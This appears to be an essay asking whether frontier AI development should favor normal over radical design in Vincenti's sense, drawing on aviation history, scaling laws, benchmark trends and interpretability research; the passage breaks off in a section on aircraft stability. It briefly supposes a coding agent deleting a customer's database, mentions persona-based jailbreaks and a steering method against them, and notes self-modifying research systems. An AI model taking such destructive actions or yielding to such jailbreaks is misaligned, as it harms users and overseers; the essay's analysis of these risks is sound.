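# Should Frontier AI Development Favor Normal over Radical Design?

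## What engineers mean by normal and radical design

Vincenti (1990), an aeronautical researcher who became a historian of technology, set out the terms normal design and radical design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. In normal design, an engineer improves a kind of device whose workings and general layout the profession already knows, such as a car with a gasoline engine or a suspension bridge. In radical design, nobody is sure how to arrange the device, or sometimes even how it would work.

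The distinction raises the question of whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who buy and regulate those systems, should prefer designs that engineers already know well. How would such a preference affect safety, and what competitive disadvantage would it bring? Writers on AI have seldom framed the question in Vincenti's terms. Much of the material for an answer comes from people who were arguing about something else, and most of them did not apply the distinction to AI.

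### Operational principles

Both terms rest on an idea older than Vincenti's book. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) about a machine's *operational principle*, which explains how its parts together achieve its purpose. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes a fuller version from Polanyi's later book *The Tacit Dimension*, in which operational principles define the machine's parts, give each part's function in the working of the whole, and state what the machine is for.

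Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* uses a pendulum clock as an example. A hanging weight turns a barrel. Gears carry the turning force to the hands and to a toothed wheel, which advances one tooth for each swing of the pendulum. The pendulum swings at a nearly constant rate, so the hands turn in proportion to the number of swings, and their position shows how much time has passed since somebody set them. This explanation is the clock's operational principle. It holds only under certain conditions. The clock has to stand upright in ordinary gravity, and it will not keep time on a ship at sea or under water.

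Polanyi argued that physics and chemistry alone cannot provide such an explanation. Even a complete physical and chemical description of an object would not be enough to work out whether it was a machine, how it worked or what it was for. The laws of nature allow the metal to take many shapes, and the engineer chooses one that makes those laws serve a purpose. *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) collects passages in which Polanyi pointed out that patent law makes much the same distinction. An inventor can patent a new operational principle, but someone who discovers a new fact about nature cannot patent it.

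An operational principle explains why a machine works but not why it fails. This matters for safety, because an engineer who knows how a device works must still find out how it can fail. Early pendulum clocks, for example, ran fast in winter and slow in summer because metal expands when it warms, which lengthens the pendulum. An account of the clock's weights, gears and swings would not lead anyone to expect this. In his Terry Lectures at Yale in the early 1960s, which Beira quotes from the manuscripts, Polanyi said that machines are liable to fail because their operational principles are embodied in materials whose laws hold regardless of those principles.

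### What the piston-engine designer took for granted

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian of technology Edward Constant described "normal technology" as what technological communities usually do, which is to improve an accepted tradition or apply it under new or more stringent conditions. He was adapting Thomas Kuhn's account of "normal science", the everyday research that scientists do within a theory they all accept. Vincenti then extended Constant's term to design, and noted that the extension was his own.

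Vincenti's example is the aircraft engine before the jet. Its designer started with most of the big decisions already made. The engine burned gasoline in cylinders and drove pistons through a four-stroke cycle (draw in air and fuel, compress, burn, expel). An air-cooled engine of high power had its cylinders in a ring around the shaft, and a liquid-cooled one had them in straight rows. Even the type of valve gear was customary. The designer's task was to cut weight and fuel consumption, or raise power, or both, which Vincenti describes as "often highly demanding within its limits".

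He defines normal design by what the engineer knows at the start: how the device works, what its customary features are, and that a device properly designed that way will probably do its job. The engine designer could expect his next engine to fly because he had a long record of similar engines that had flown, as well as a theory of engines.

An operational principle does not settle a design's customary features. For example, burning fuel can push a piston and turn a shaft with the cylinders in almost any arrangement. Vincenti called the general shape and arrangement that engineers agree best embodies a principle its *normal configuration*. In *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, Van Gorp and Van de Poel reduce the distinction to whether the designer starts with an operational principle and a normal configuration, as in normal design, or does not, as in radical design.

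A designer can also lack or discard only the operational principle or only the normal configuration. A flying wing, which has no tail and hardly any fuselage, keeps the operational principle of an ordinary airplane but abandons the normal configuration. This makes it a radical design, though less radical than an aircraft that stayed up by some new means.

The inventors of the turbojet gave up both. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves the back of the engine at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward. The engine has no pistons and no propeller. The inventors could not assume that the compressor and turbine would be efficient enough to leave any useful thrust, that a flame would burn steadily in such fast-moving air, or that the turbine blades would survive the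 heat. They also had no customary layout to start from. In Vincenti's account, radical designers work on a kind of device that is new to them, with "no presumption of success". They therefore aim only to make something that works well enough to be worth developing further.

### Why anyone gave up the piston engine

Piston engines were improving quickly in the 1920s, but Frank Whittle, then a cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, argued in a 1928 term thesis for replacing them. According to HistoryNet, he expected speeds to rise rapidly and saw that fast aircraft would have to fly high, where the air offers less resistance. Piston engines and propellers lose efficiency at high altitude, so speed and altitude would both reach a limit without a new kind of propulsion.

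A simplified version of the textbook aerodynamics (not Whittle's own figures) shows how severe the problem is. The drag on an aircraft is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2 S\,C_D$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_D$ a number that depends on the aircraft's shape and its angle to the airflow. Lift follows the same formula with a different coefficient, and in level flight it has to equal the aircraft's weight. At 12,000 meters the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level. An aircraft that keeps the same angle to the airflow must therefore fly twice as fast to stay up, and its drag comes out exactly the same as before. Twice the speed for the same drag is a splendid bargain.

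The engine is the problem. Power is drag times speed, so the aircraft now needs twice the power. But a plain piston engine takes in air at a quarter of the density, so it can burn only about a quarter of the fuel on each stroke and produces roughly a quarter of its sea-level power. That is about an eighth of the power the aircraft needs.

Engineers could partly solve the problem within the normal design by adding a turbocharger, which uses the engine's exhaust gas to spin a turbine that pumps extra air into the cylinders. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* credits American turbochargers with letting piston-engined warplanes reach unprecedented speeds and altitudes.

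Turbochargers do nothing for the propeller, however. The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it goes round, so its speed through the air is

$$V_{\text{tip}} = \sqrt{V^2 + (\pi n d)^2}$$

for a propeller of diameter $d$ that turns $n$ times a second. Take a three-meter propeller at 25 turns a second. Its tips go round at about 236 meters per second. If the aircraft flies at 200 meters per second (720 kilometers an hour), the tips cut through the air at about 309, and the speed of sound at 12,000 meters is only about 295. Near that speed shock waves form on the blades, drag climbs steeply, and less and less of the engine's power turns into thrust. A smaller or slower propeller puts the problem off without removing it, since the aircraft's forward speed is itself creeping toward the speed of sound.

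Whittle considered rockets and gas turbines. According to *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he settled on a gas turbine with no piston engine or propeller after his posting to the Central Flying School in September 1929. Hans von Ohain came up with the turbojet independently in Germany. His engine flew there in August 1939, before Whittle's flew in May 1941.

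Constant calls a reason like Whittle's a *presumptive anomaly*. Engineers have scientific grounds to expect that an established device, though it has not failed, will fail or do badly under some future conditions, or that a radically different device would do much better. He contrasts this with a functional failure, where the trouble has already appeared in practice. In 1928 the evidence against the piston engine was almost all calculation.

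The calculation turned out to be right. According to NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024), aircraft with piston engines and propellers reached their limits of altitude, range and speed around the Second World War. Anyone who had waited for the old design to visibly stop improving would have started about ten years after Whittle did. The United States nearly waited that long, which *Invention & Technology* attributes to its success with turbochargers. That advantage almost became a misfortune, because Britain and Germany, which lacked it, looked for another route to high performance and moved beyond the piston engine.

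We should be careful about generalizing from this one case. Historians write books about the turbojet because it worked. Much less has been written about engineers who had a good theoretical reason to abandon an established design but whose replacement failed, and nobody knows how many of them there were. Vincenti himself remarks that design looks more orderly in retrospect than it usually is. Whittle's argument gave people a reason to look for a new engine, but they still had to find out on the test bench whether the turbojet would be that engine and whether it would be safe to fly with.

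### Degrees and levels

Vincenti attached several qualifications to his distinction, and they matter for anyone who wants to use it.

It is a matter of degree. He grants that there are middle levels of novelty where normal and radical are hard to tell apart, and thinks the difference real enough to work with anyway. Jackson adds that no design is radical in every respect, because designers always bring something with them. Karl Benz had already worked successfully on gasoline engines when he applied for the patent on his first car. What he lacked was a way to steer two front wheels, which have to turn through different angles on a bend, and that is probably why the car had only one. It was unstable on any but the smoothest surface. A builder of horse-drawn carriages had patented a solution some seventy years earlier, and Benz did not know of it. (So radical designers can suffer from ignorance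 of things that other people know, as well as of things that nobody does.)

The distinction also applies separately at each *design level*, meaning each part of a system that one might judge. Vincenti's hierarchy for aircraft runs from the definition of the project, through the overall layout and major components such as the wing, down to very specific problems such as the wing's cross-section. A design can be radical at one level and normal at the next. Whittle's radical engine, for example, first flew in a small monoplane with a mostly normal airframe. Whether an aircraft is a normal design therefore depends on which part of it one means. Vincenti returned to this point in *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992). The case studies in his book, on matters such as propellers, flush rivets and the flying qualities that pilots want, come mostly from the lower levels.

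Normal design can also involve a good deal of novelty and invention, and it changes incrementally as designers set themselves harder goals. The great majority of engineering is normal design. It is the main work of the big design offices at firms like Boeing and General Motors, and for each famous innovator there are thousands of engineers who combine off-the-shelf technologies, then test and adjust them until they work.

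The word "radical" is confusing because many writers use it for a large improvement in performance. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, for instance, defines radical innovations as those that allow "quantum leaps". Vincenti uses the word to describe what designers know when they begin, regardless of how well the result performs. In his sense, piston engines became enormously more powerful through decades of normal design, and Benz's first car was a radical design even though it was hard to steer.

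A radical design does not stay radical. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) cites Vincenti for the view that invention is a source of the operational principles and normal configurations that later designs build on. An engineer who joins a jet-engine company today takes the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine for granted, much as her predecessors took the piston for granted.

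### A description, not a recommendation

Vincenti described normal and radical design without ranking them. He wrote about normal design because it is most of what engineers do, and because the knowledge it requires is more limited in scope and therefore easier to study. The claim that developers *should* prefer normal design needs a separate argument.

Jackson comes close to supplying one. He holds that repertoires of normal designs are the indispensable basis of reliable engineering, and that software has disappointed people largely because too few of its branches have specialized enough to develop them. His claim is about the dependability of systems such as radiotherapy machines and power-station controls, and he made it years before today's large AI models existed. It does not settle what to do when a familiar design is approaching a limit.

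To apply to AI, the argument needs at least two premises that Vincenti's description does not contain. The first is that a normal design exists for the job in question. The second is that the experience behind that design covers the conditions in which people will use it. A presumptive anomaly is a reason to doubt that the experience will carry over to those conditions.

### Frontier models, and four properties that people confuse

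A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic controlled by a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers choose the network's structure and gather an enormous body of text and other data, but the weights are set by *training* rather than by hand. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program can check, such as working code. An *agent* is an AI system, now usually built around such a model, that pursues a task by taking many actions on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result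 to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

People who argue about whether to build such systems often run together four properties that can come apart: normal, narrow, predictable and understood.

Whether a design is *normal* depends on what its engineers already knew and what they kept from earlier designs. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word differently in the phrase "AI as normal technology", which refers to the view that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.) A system is *narrow* if its makers built or restricted it to do one kind of task. The first turbojets were narrow, since they only produced thrust, but their design was radical. A personal computer has a normal design and a huge range of uses.

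A system is *predictable* if people can forecast its behavior under stated conditions, and people *understand* it if they can explain why it behaves as it does. Engineers often work with systems they can predict but don't understand well. The B-24 bomber of the Second World War flew on a wing whose inventor, David Davis, had no sound theory of why it should work. People can also understand a system without being able to predict it. Any physics student can write down the equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hung from the end of another), but nobody can say where it will be a minute after a vigorous push.

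Understanding also comes in several kinds. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* argues that explicit knowledge of how to carry out procedures is a distinct type that does not fit properly into Vincenti's categories. On that view, a developer can be expert at running a training procedure and still have little idea how the trained model reaches its answers. Polanyi's remark about machines also applies to AI, though he did not have AI in mind. A complete list of a model's weights, with a record of every multiplication, would not explain how the parts together achieve the model's purpose. The argument that narrow systems are safer because people can predict them may therefore be a good one, but it does not support normal design until someone shows how predictability and normal design are connected.

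A preference for normal design could also apply separately to research (what laboratories investigate), release (what companies make available to others) and use (what a hospital or a bank installs for a given job). One can want laboratories to try radical designs and still want hospitals to buy conventional ones, which is roughly how aviation treated the jet engine while it was still on the test bench. The boundary between research and release is harder to maintain with agents, because a company can put an unreleased model to work on its own computers, with real tools and files. A rule that covered only what customers receive would not cover that work.

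## Telling whether an AI system is a normal or a radical design

Vincenti's definition can serve as a procedure. At each design level, ask three questions. Do engineers know the operational principle? Have they settled on a configuration? Do systems of this kind have a record of success in the use that someone has in mind? If every answer is yes, the design is normal at that level. If engineers lack or have abandoned the principle or the configuration, it is radical. Sometimes only the record is missing. Anyone who takes a pendulum clock to sea has a normal design and no good reason to trust it, and the word for such a case here is *untried*. (The ideas behind these questions are Vincenti's, but the procedure and its application to AI are not.)

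Jackson argues that a software engineer's real product is the behavior the software brings about in the world. He would judge a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the prescribed dose in the right place, rather than by its code. By that standard, an AI system's record is how it has performed in use, and a high score on a medical examination is weak evidence of how a model will do on a hospital ward.

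### A frontier model at five levels

Nearly all language models whose designs are public use some version of the *transformer*, a network architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The design is normal at the level of architecture, because engineers can explain what each of these pieces is for and rival companies keep choosing the same arrangement.

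Training is mostly normal too. Engineers understand how it adjusts the weights, and for years they have started by training models to predict the next token. Training on problems whose answers a program can check became a standard part of frontier development only after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers are still changing their training methods.

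The answers are different for the trained model's internal workings, which are radical by the first two questions. Training set the weights, so nobody chose the configuration, and nobody can explain in general how the weights work together to write a proof or refuse a request. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, surveyed about 300 papers on learned models in uses such as driverless cars, and concluded that formally specifying the design of such models is generally not feasible. Developers specify the training data instead, and the model may learn something other than what they intended.

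The product consists of the model and the software around it, such as the chat window, standing instructions, content filters and logs. Most of this is ordinary software, and companies have sold chat products with roughly the same structure since late 2022.

Most developers run AI agents in much the same simple loop, in which the model takes an action, receives the result, and acts again. An agent's track record, however, is specific to particular jobs, so one that has fixed thousands of small bugs is still untested at managing a company's payments.

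When a company trains a larger model of the accepted kind, its architecture and training are about as normal as design gets, since the company is extending a tradition under harder conditions. But the project is radical at the level above those two, because a larger network gives the training process more room to form parts that nobody specified. An engine designer who enlarges a cylinder, by contrast, knows what a cylinder does, and therefore roughly what a bigger one will do.

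### What a scaling law predicts

There is one thing about the larger model that developers can forecast well. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that links a model's average prediction error to its size and the amount of text in its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and arrived at

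$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The *loss* $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant 1.69 is a floor on the loss, because no model can fully predict what people will write.

Take 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which are the figures for Chinchilla, the model that the same researchers built. The formula gives

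$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Now make both numbers ten times larger. Computation grows roughly with their product, so this costs about a hundred times as much. The result is

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

$e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens. A hundredfold increase in computation raises it from 14.4% to 16.3%.

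Such forecasts have worked across large differences in computation. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The constants in the formula above are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original paper's graphs and got different constants. With theirs, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12.

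The larger limitation is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and acquiring it reduces a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.00005, about 1/2,500 of the improvement calculated above. A model could therefore acquire an ability or a bad habit without visibly changing the loss curve.

Some abilities can still be predicted. OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, showed a less regular pattern. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

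Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds on about 11% of answers, while one that gets each token right 95% of the time succeeds on about 60%. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sharp jump in the score. This is a good point about measurement, but it helps a developer only if she knows beforehand which skill to measure. It also does little for users, who need the whole answer to be right.

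### The capability trend, and a model that departed from it

A cruder way to forecast is to extend a line through past test scores, without using the loss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's place on the scale to its expected score. This lets it compare models from different years even when the older tests have become too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

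In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. The fit is a straight line through only 13 models, each the best at the time, but they lie close to it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* as a record and above the earlier trend. The trend line predicts about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 therefore scored about six points above the prediction, or some five months early, and just inside the top of the interval. The comparison is approximate because scores shift by a point or so when Epoch recalculates the index. One such result does not overturn the trend. It may be the start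 of a faster trend, or it may be chance.

The earlier break was much bigger. Extending the 6-point line to November 2026 would have given an expected best score of about 146, which is 28 points too low because developers changed the training method. The change kept the transformer and kept next-token prediction as the foundation, so by the three questions it was a modification within a mostly normal design, but it still more than doubled the pace of improvement. A steady trend is good evidence about future scores as long as developers keep doing what produced it.

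A single index also hides differences between subjects. Lee split the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone choosing a coding agent by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

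Test scores also fall short of a record of success at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One research group's tasks are a small sample of the world's jobs, but results on real work are the kind of evidence needed to judge whether a system has a record of success, and these results did not show one.

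### Do the parts have names?

One quick test of whether a normal design exists, based on an observation by Jackson, is whether the parts have standard names. Between 1985 and 1987, software defects in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine caused it to give several patients massive overdoses of radiation. Investigators later published an excellent analysis of the accidents. Jackson noticed that their diagrams used standard names for the hardware parts, such as the turntable, the flattener and the electron scan magnet. The software parts had no standard names, so the investigators had to use descriptions like "tasks and subroutines in the code blamed for the Tyler accidents" or the programmer's own labels from the code.

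Jackson thinks the missing names had consequences. Because radiotherapy software had no standard design, the investigators could not recommend a specific design change that other manufacturers would recognize. They identified particular errors, but their recommendations were mostly general ones about documentation, testing and good coding practice. He writes that the Therac errors recurred in radiotherapy software some 25 years later.

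A frontier model's architecture passes the same test easily, since any engineer in the field knows what an attention layer is. So does the software around an agent, with its tool calls, permissions and sandbox (a closed-off area where the agent can run programs without touching anything else). If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, investigators can name the tool it used and the permission that somebody should have withheld, but they have no standard name for whatever in the model led it to choose that command. Their recommendations will then probably concern permissions, monitoring and more testing, much as the Therac recommendations concerned process.

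To pass the test, a design needs parts that are named for their functions, ideally with the same names in one company's models as in another's. The flattener, for example, is named for what it does, which is even out the beam. Every part of a transformer has a label, but one such as "layer 12, attention head 7" gives only the part's location.

Names alone also don't prove that a design is normal, because people can agree on a word for something they badly misunderstand. The test is therefore better for ruling out a normal design than for confirming one.

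### How far interpretability has gotten

*Interpretability* research, which began well before today's chatbots, tries to supply the missing names and explanations. Mohseni and colleagues describe a method that highlighted the parts of camera images a steering network responded to, which were lane markings, road edges and parked cars. They add that designers used such methods mainly to improve their networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

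Language models are harder to interpret because a model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for a single idea. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activity as a combination of a few *features* from a dictionary that may contain millions. They label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, then turn it up or down and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

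Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. They replaced those features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also watched it add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and the two together gave 95. (Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.)

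For these small tasks, the researchers had something close to an operational principle in Polanyi's sense. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered one prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also not a frontier model, as it scores 127 on the Epoch index, 47 points below Fable 5.2.

Other results from 2025 were mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that a much simpler detector was better than such features at detecting harmful requests. The team gave that line of work a lower priority. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small models to be interpretable by keeping nearly all the weights at zero. They could then trace the complete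 mechanism for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Such models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability.

I find the OpenAI result more interesting for a preference for normal design, because in it legible parts are a requirement that a designer can set at the start by accepting a trade-off. The trade-off is so large that nobody would build a frontier model this way.

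In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the activity of three openly available models that tracked how closely each kept to its usual character as a helpful assistant. People sometimes get harmful responses from a model by persuading it to play a different character. When the researchers kept the activity within its usual range along that pattern, harmful responses to such attempts fell by half or more. This gives engineers a way to influence a model's behavior without explaining how the model works. Such methods are useful, and plenty of engineering has started with them, but a regulator who asked why the model refuses some requests and not others would still not get a full answer.

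Researchers can name many of a model's learned parts and explain how the parts work together to produce some simple behaviors. But they can't yet draw a diagram of a whole frontier model that is anything like the labeled diagram of the Therac-25's hardware, so the model's learned workings still count as radical design.

### Three systems compared

The procedure is easier to judge on particular systems. Three examples are an image classifier that looks for cracks in bottles on a production line, a coding agent, and a system that automates AI research by proposing experiments, running them and using the results to build better models.

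| Design level | Bottle-inspection classifier | Coding agent | System that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Normal | Normal | Normal at first, but the system may replace it |
| Training method | Normal | Mostly normal, with newer practice on checkable tasks | Normal at first, but changing it is part of the job |
| Learned workings | Radical, though researchers can explain some of what such networks detect | Radical, with a few behaviors explained | Radical, and different in each successor |
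| Product | Normal | Becoming normal | Radical, with no customary division of work between people and AI |
| Acting as an agent | Does not apply | Normal for routine programming, untried in many other jobs | Untried at best |

The bottle classifier is a more normal design than the others, but not an entirely normal one. Its engineers supply photographs and let training find a rule for recognizing cracks, rather than writing the rule themselves. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of car-safety practice which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to learned models, including narrow ones. But the classifier has a fixed camera, steady lighting and a stream of bottles that look like those in its training photographs, so its past performance is evidence of how it will perform in future. If the factory switches from clear glass to green, the classifier will be untested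 on the new bottles.

There are signs that a normal configuration is forming for coding agents. Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, a service for running agents, can host Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several rivals, and each agent can work with a range of models. Interchangeable parts usually indicate that an industry has agreed on a layout. Coding agents are also heavily used. *moving faster than policy*, by the newsletter writer heeki, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The figure is secondhand, and it measures the volume of code, not how much of it needed repair or how closely people checked it. Still, an engineer who gives an agent a routine programming task today has some experience to draw on.

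The research system is the hardest case because, besides being more capable, it may replace itself with a system that has a different training method or architecture. A record of success is evidence about designs similar to the ones that earned it, so after such a change the system's record describes a design that no longer exists. This is a more specific version of a concern in *We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, which lists the ability to self-modify among the properties that make a model less safe, since the model may develop in ways its operators did not foresee. People could keep such a system closer to normal design by letting it improve data or speed up code while they hold the architecture and training method fixed.

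### Are frontier models normal, then?

The first argument for calling a new AI model a normal design is that its engineers know at the start which architecture to use and how to train it, and they can forecast its loss before paying for the training run. Experience also gives them good reason to expect it to be better than the last model, whereas Vincenti's radical designer cannot presume success.

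Normal design doesn't require complete understanding either, as the Davis wing on the B-24 showed. Brewers made dependable beer for centuries before anyone knew what yeast was, and it seems wrong to call each batch a radical design.

I think the brewing comparison also shows the argument's limits. The brewers had a reliable process. When a batch went sour, they could throw it away and clean the barrels, but they could not say what had gone wrong inside it. Frontier developers are in a similar position. "Predict the next token, then reward good answers" explains how to make a model, but an operational principle has to explain how the finished model works, and no such explanation exists for most of what a frontier model does.

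The wing comparison has a different weakness. A wing has one job, and engineers can test it across the speeds and angles at which the aircraft will fly. Janků and colleagues point out that the same AI model could be an aircraft designer or a drug tester, depending on its instructions. They conclude that there is no established science for managing AI's risks, and complain that current safety work mostly fixes problems after they appear. Engineers in mature fields also learn from failures, so this alone would not make the design radical. It matters more for AI because a new model brings new abilities, people put those abilities to new uses, and the fixes from the last model may not cover them.

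I think a frontier model is a radical design made by a largely normal process, a combination with no very close parallel among Vincenti's aircraft. In practice, the system should be classified at the level where the failure you are worried about would start. If a hospital worries that a service will go down on a busy night, the product level matters most, and the design is fairly normal. If it worries that an agent with access to patient records will do something nobody asked for, the classification depends on the model's learned workings, and the hospital is buying a radical design even if the chat window looks familiar.

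## How a design becomes well understood, and how long it takes

A radical design can become a normal one, as the turbojet did, but this takes work, which is the subject of much of Vincenti's book. Three of his cases, all from American aviation in the first half of the twentieth century, show how engineers learned what they could not learn from theory, and how many years it took.

### Propellers, one family at a time

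In 1916 no theory was good enough to design a propeller from. Every part of a blade meets the air at a different speed and angle. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University decided to measure instead. They built a wind tunnel on the campus and tested model propellers until 1926 for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, puts the contract at $4,000 and the number of propellers at 125. (Jackson says 150.)

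Their method was *parameter variation*, which goes like this:

1. List the features that might matter. For a propeller these include the blade's outline, cross-section and pitch (roughly, its twist), as well as the speed of the air and the rate of rotation.
2. Make a family of models that covers the useful range of shapes. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, started with 48, which is the number of combinations you get from three values of one feature and two values of each of four others.
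3. Run each model while changing one condition at a time. Durand kept the wind steady, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and varied the propeller's revolutions. He measured the thrust and the torque, the latter from the twist in a spring.
4. Turn the measurements into curves, so that a designer can estimate the performance of a propeller nobody has built.
5. Check the curves against full-size propellers in flight.

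In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, Durand and Lesley then extended the family with new shapes and an adjustable-pitch model.

The fourth step needs a little theory, because the models were only three feet across. Suppose that for a given shape the thrust $T$ depends only on the air's density $\rho$, the airspeed $V$, the revolutions per second $n$ and the diameter $D$. The units on the two sides have to match, and that forces the relation into the form

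$$T = \rho\, n^2 D^4\, f\!\left(\frac{V}{nD}\right)$$

where $f$ is a single curve that the wind tunnel can supply. One curve then covers propellers of every size, as long as they have the same shape. For example, a three-foot model turning at 1,960 revolutions a minute in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same $V/nD$ as a 98-inch propeller turning at 1,800 on an airplane that flies at 100 miles an hour.

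In 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers in flight. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reported efficiencies close to those of the scale models. Thrust and power were both 6 to 10% higher than the models predicted, but these errors largely canceled because efficiency is useful power divided by power absorbed. Crowley and Mixson flew another five propellers and, in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight* (1927), reported efficiencies consistently below the models'. They thought the main reason was probably the higher tip speed of full-size blades.

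The example above shows how that could happen. When $V/nD$ is the same, tip speed rises in proportion to airspeed, so the full-size tips move 2.5 times as fast as the model's, at about 239 meters per second instead of 95. The formula leaves out the speed of sound, which is about 340 meters per second. That omission hardly matters at 95 meters per second but starts to matter at 239, so no test in a 40-mile-an-hour wind would have revealed the problem.

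The catalog was still a great success. Painter writes that aircraft engineers used it for many years, and that it became more valuable in the 1930s, when pilots could change a propeller's pitch in flight.

### What pilots meant by a good airplane

By about 1918 pilots were asking for airplanes that were stable, responsive and unsurprising to fly. Designers couldn't work directly from a request that vague, and it took until about 1940 to work out which measurable properties of an airplane would satisfy the pilots.

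For a long time people did not agree that an airplane should be stable, meaning that it should return to level flight by itself after a gust. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine was unstable, and so was the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of pilots learned to fly. In 1921, after two years of the most extensive flight tests up to then, a NACA engineer and a test pilot wrote that pilots generally could not tell a stable machine from an unstable one if the control forces were small. The need for stability had become "obvious" by 1935, according to *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* in Invention & Technology.

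The 1921 tests may have been right at the time, but the pilot's job had since changed. Flights had become longer, so constant correction wore pilots out. Pilots also landed faster, flew through cloud on instruments, and took their hands off the controls to work the radio.

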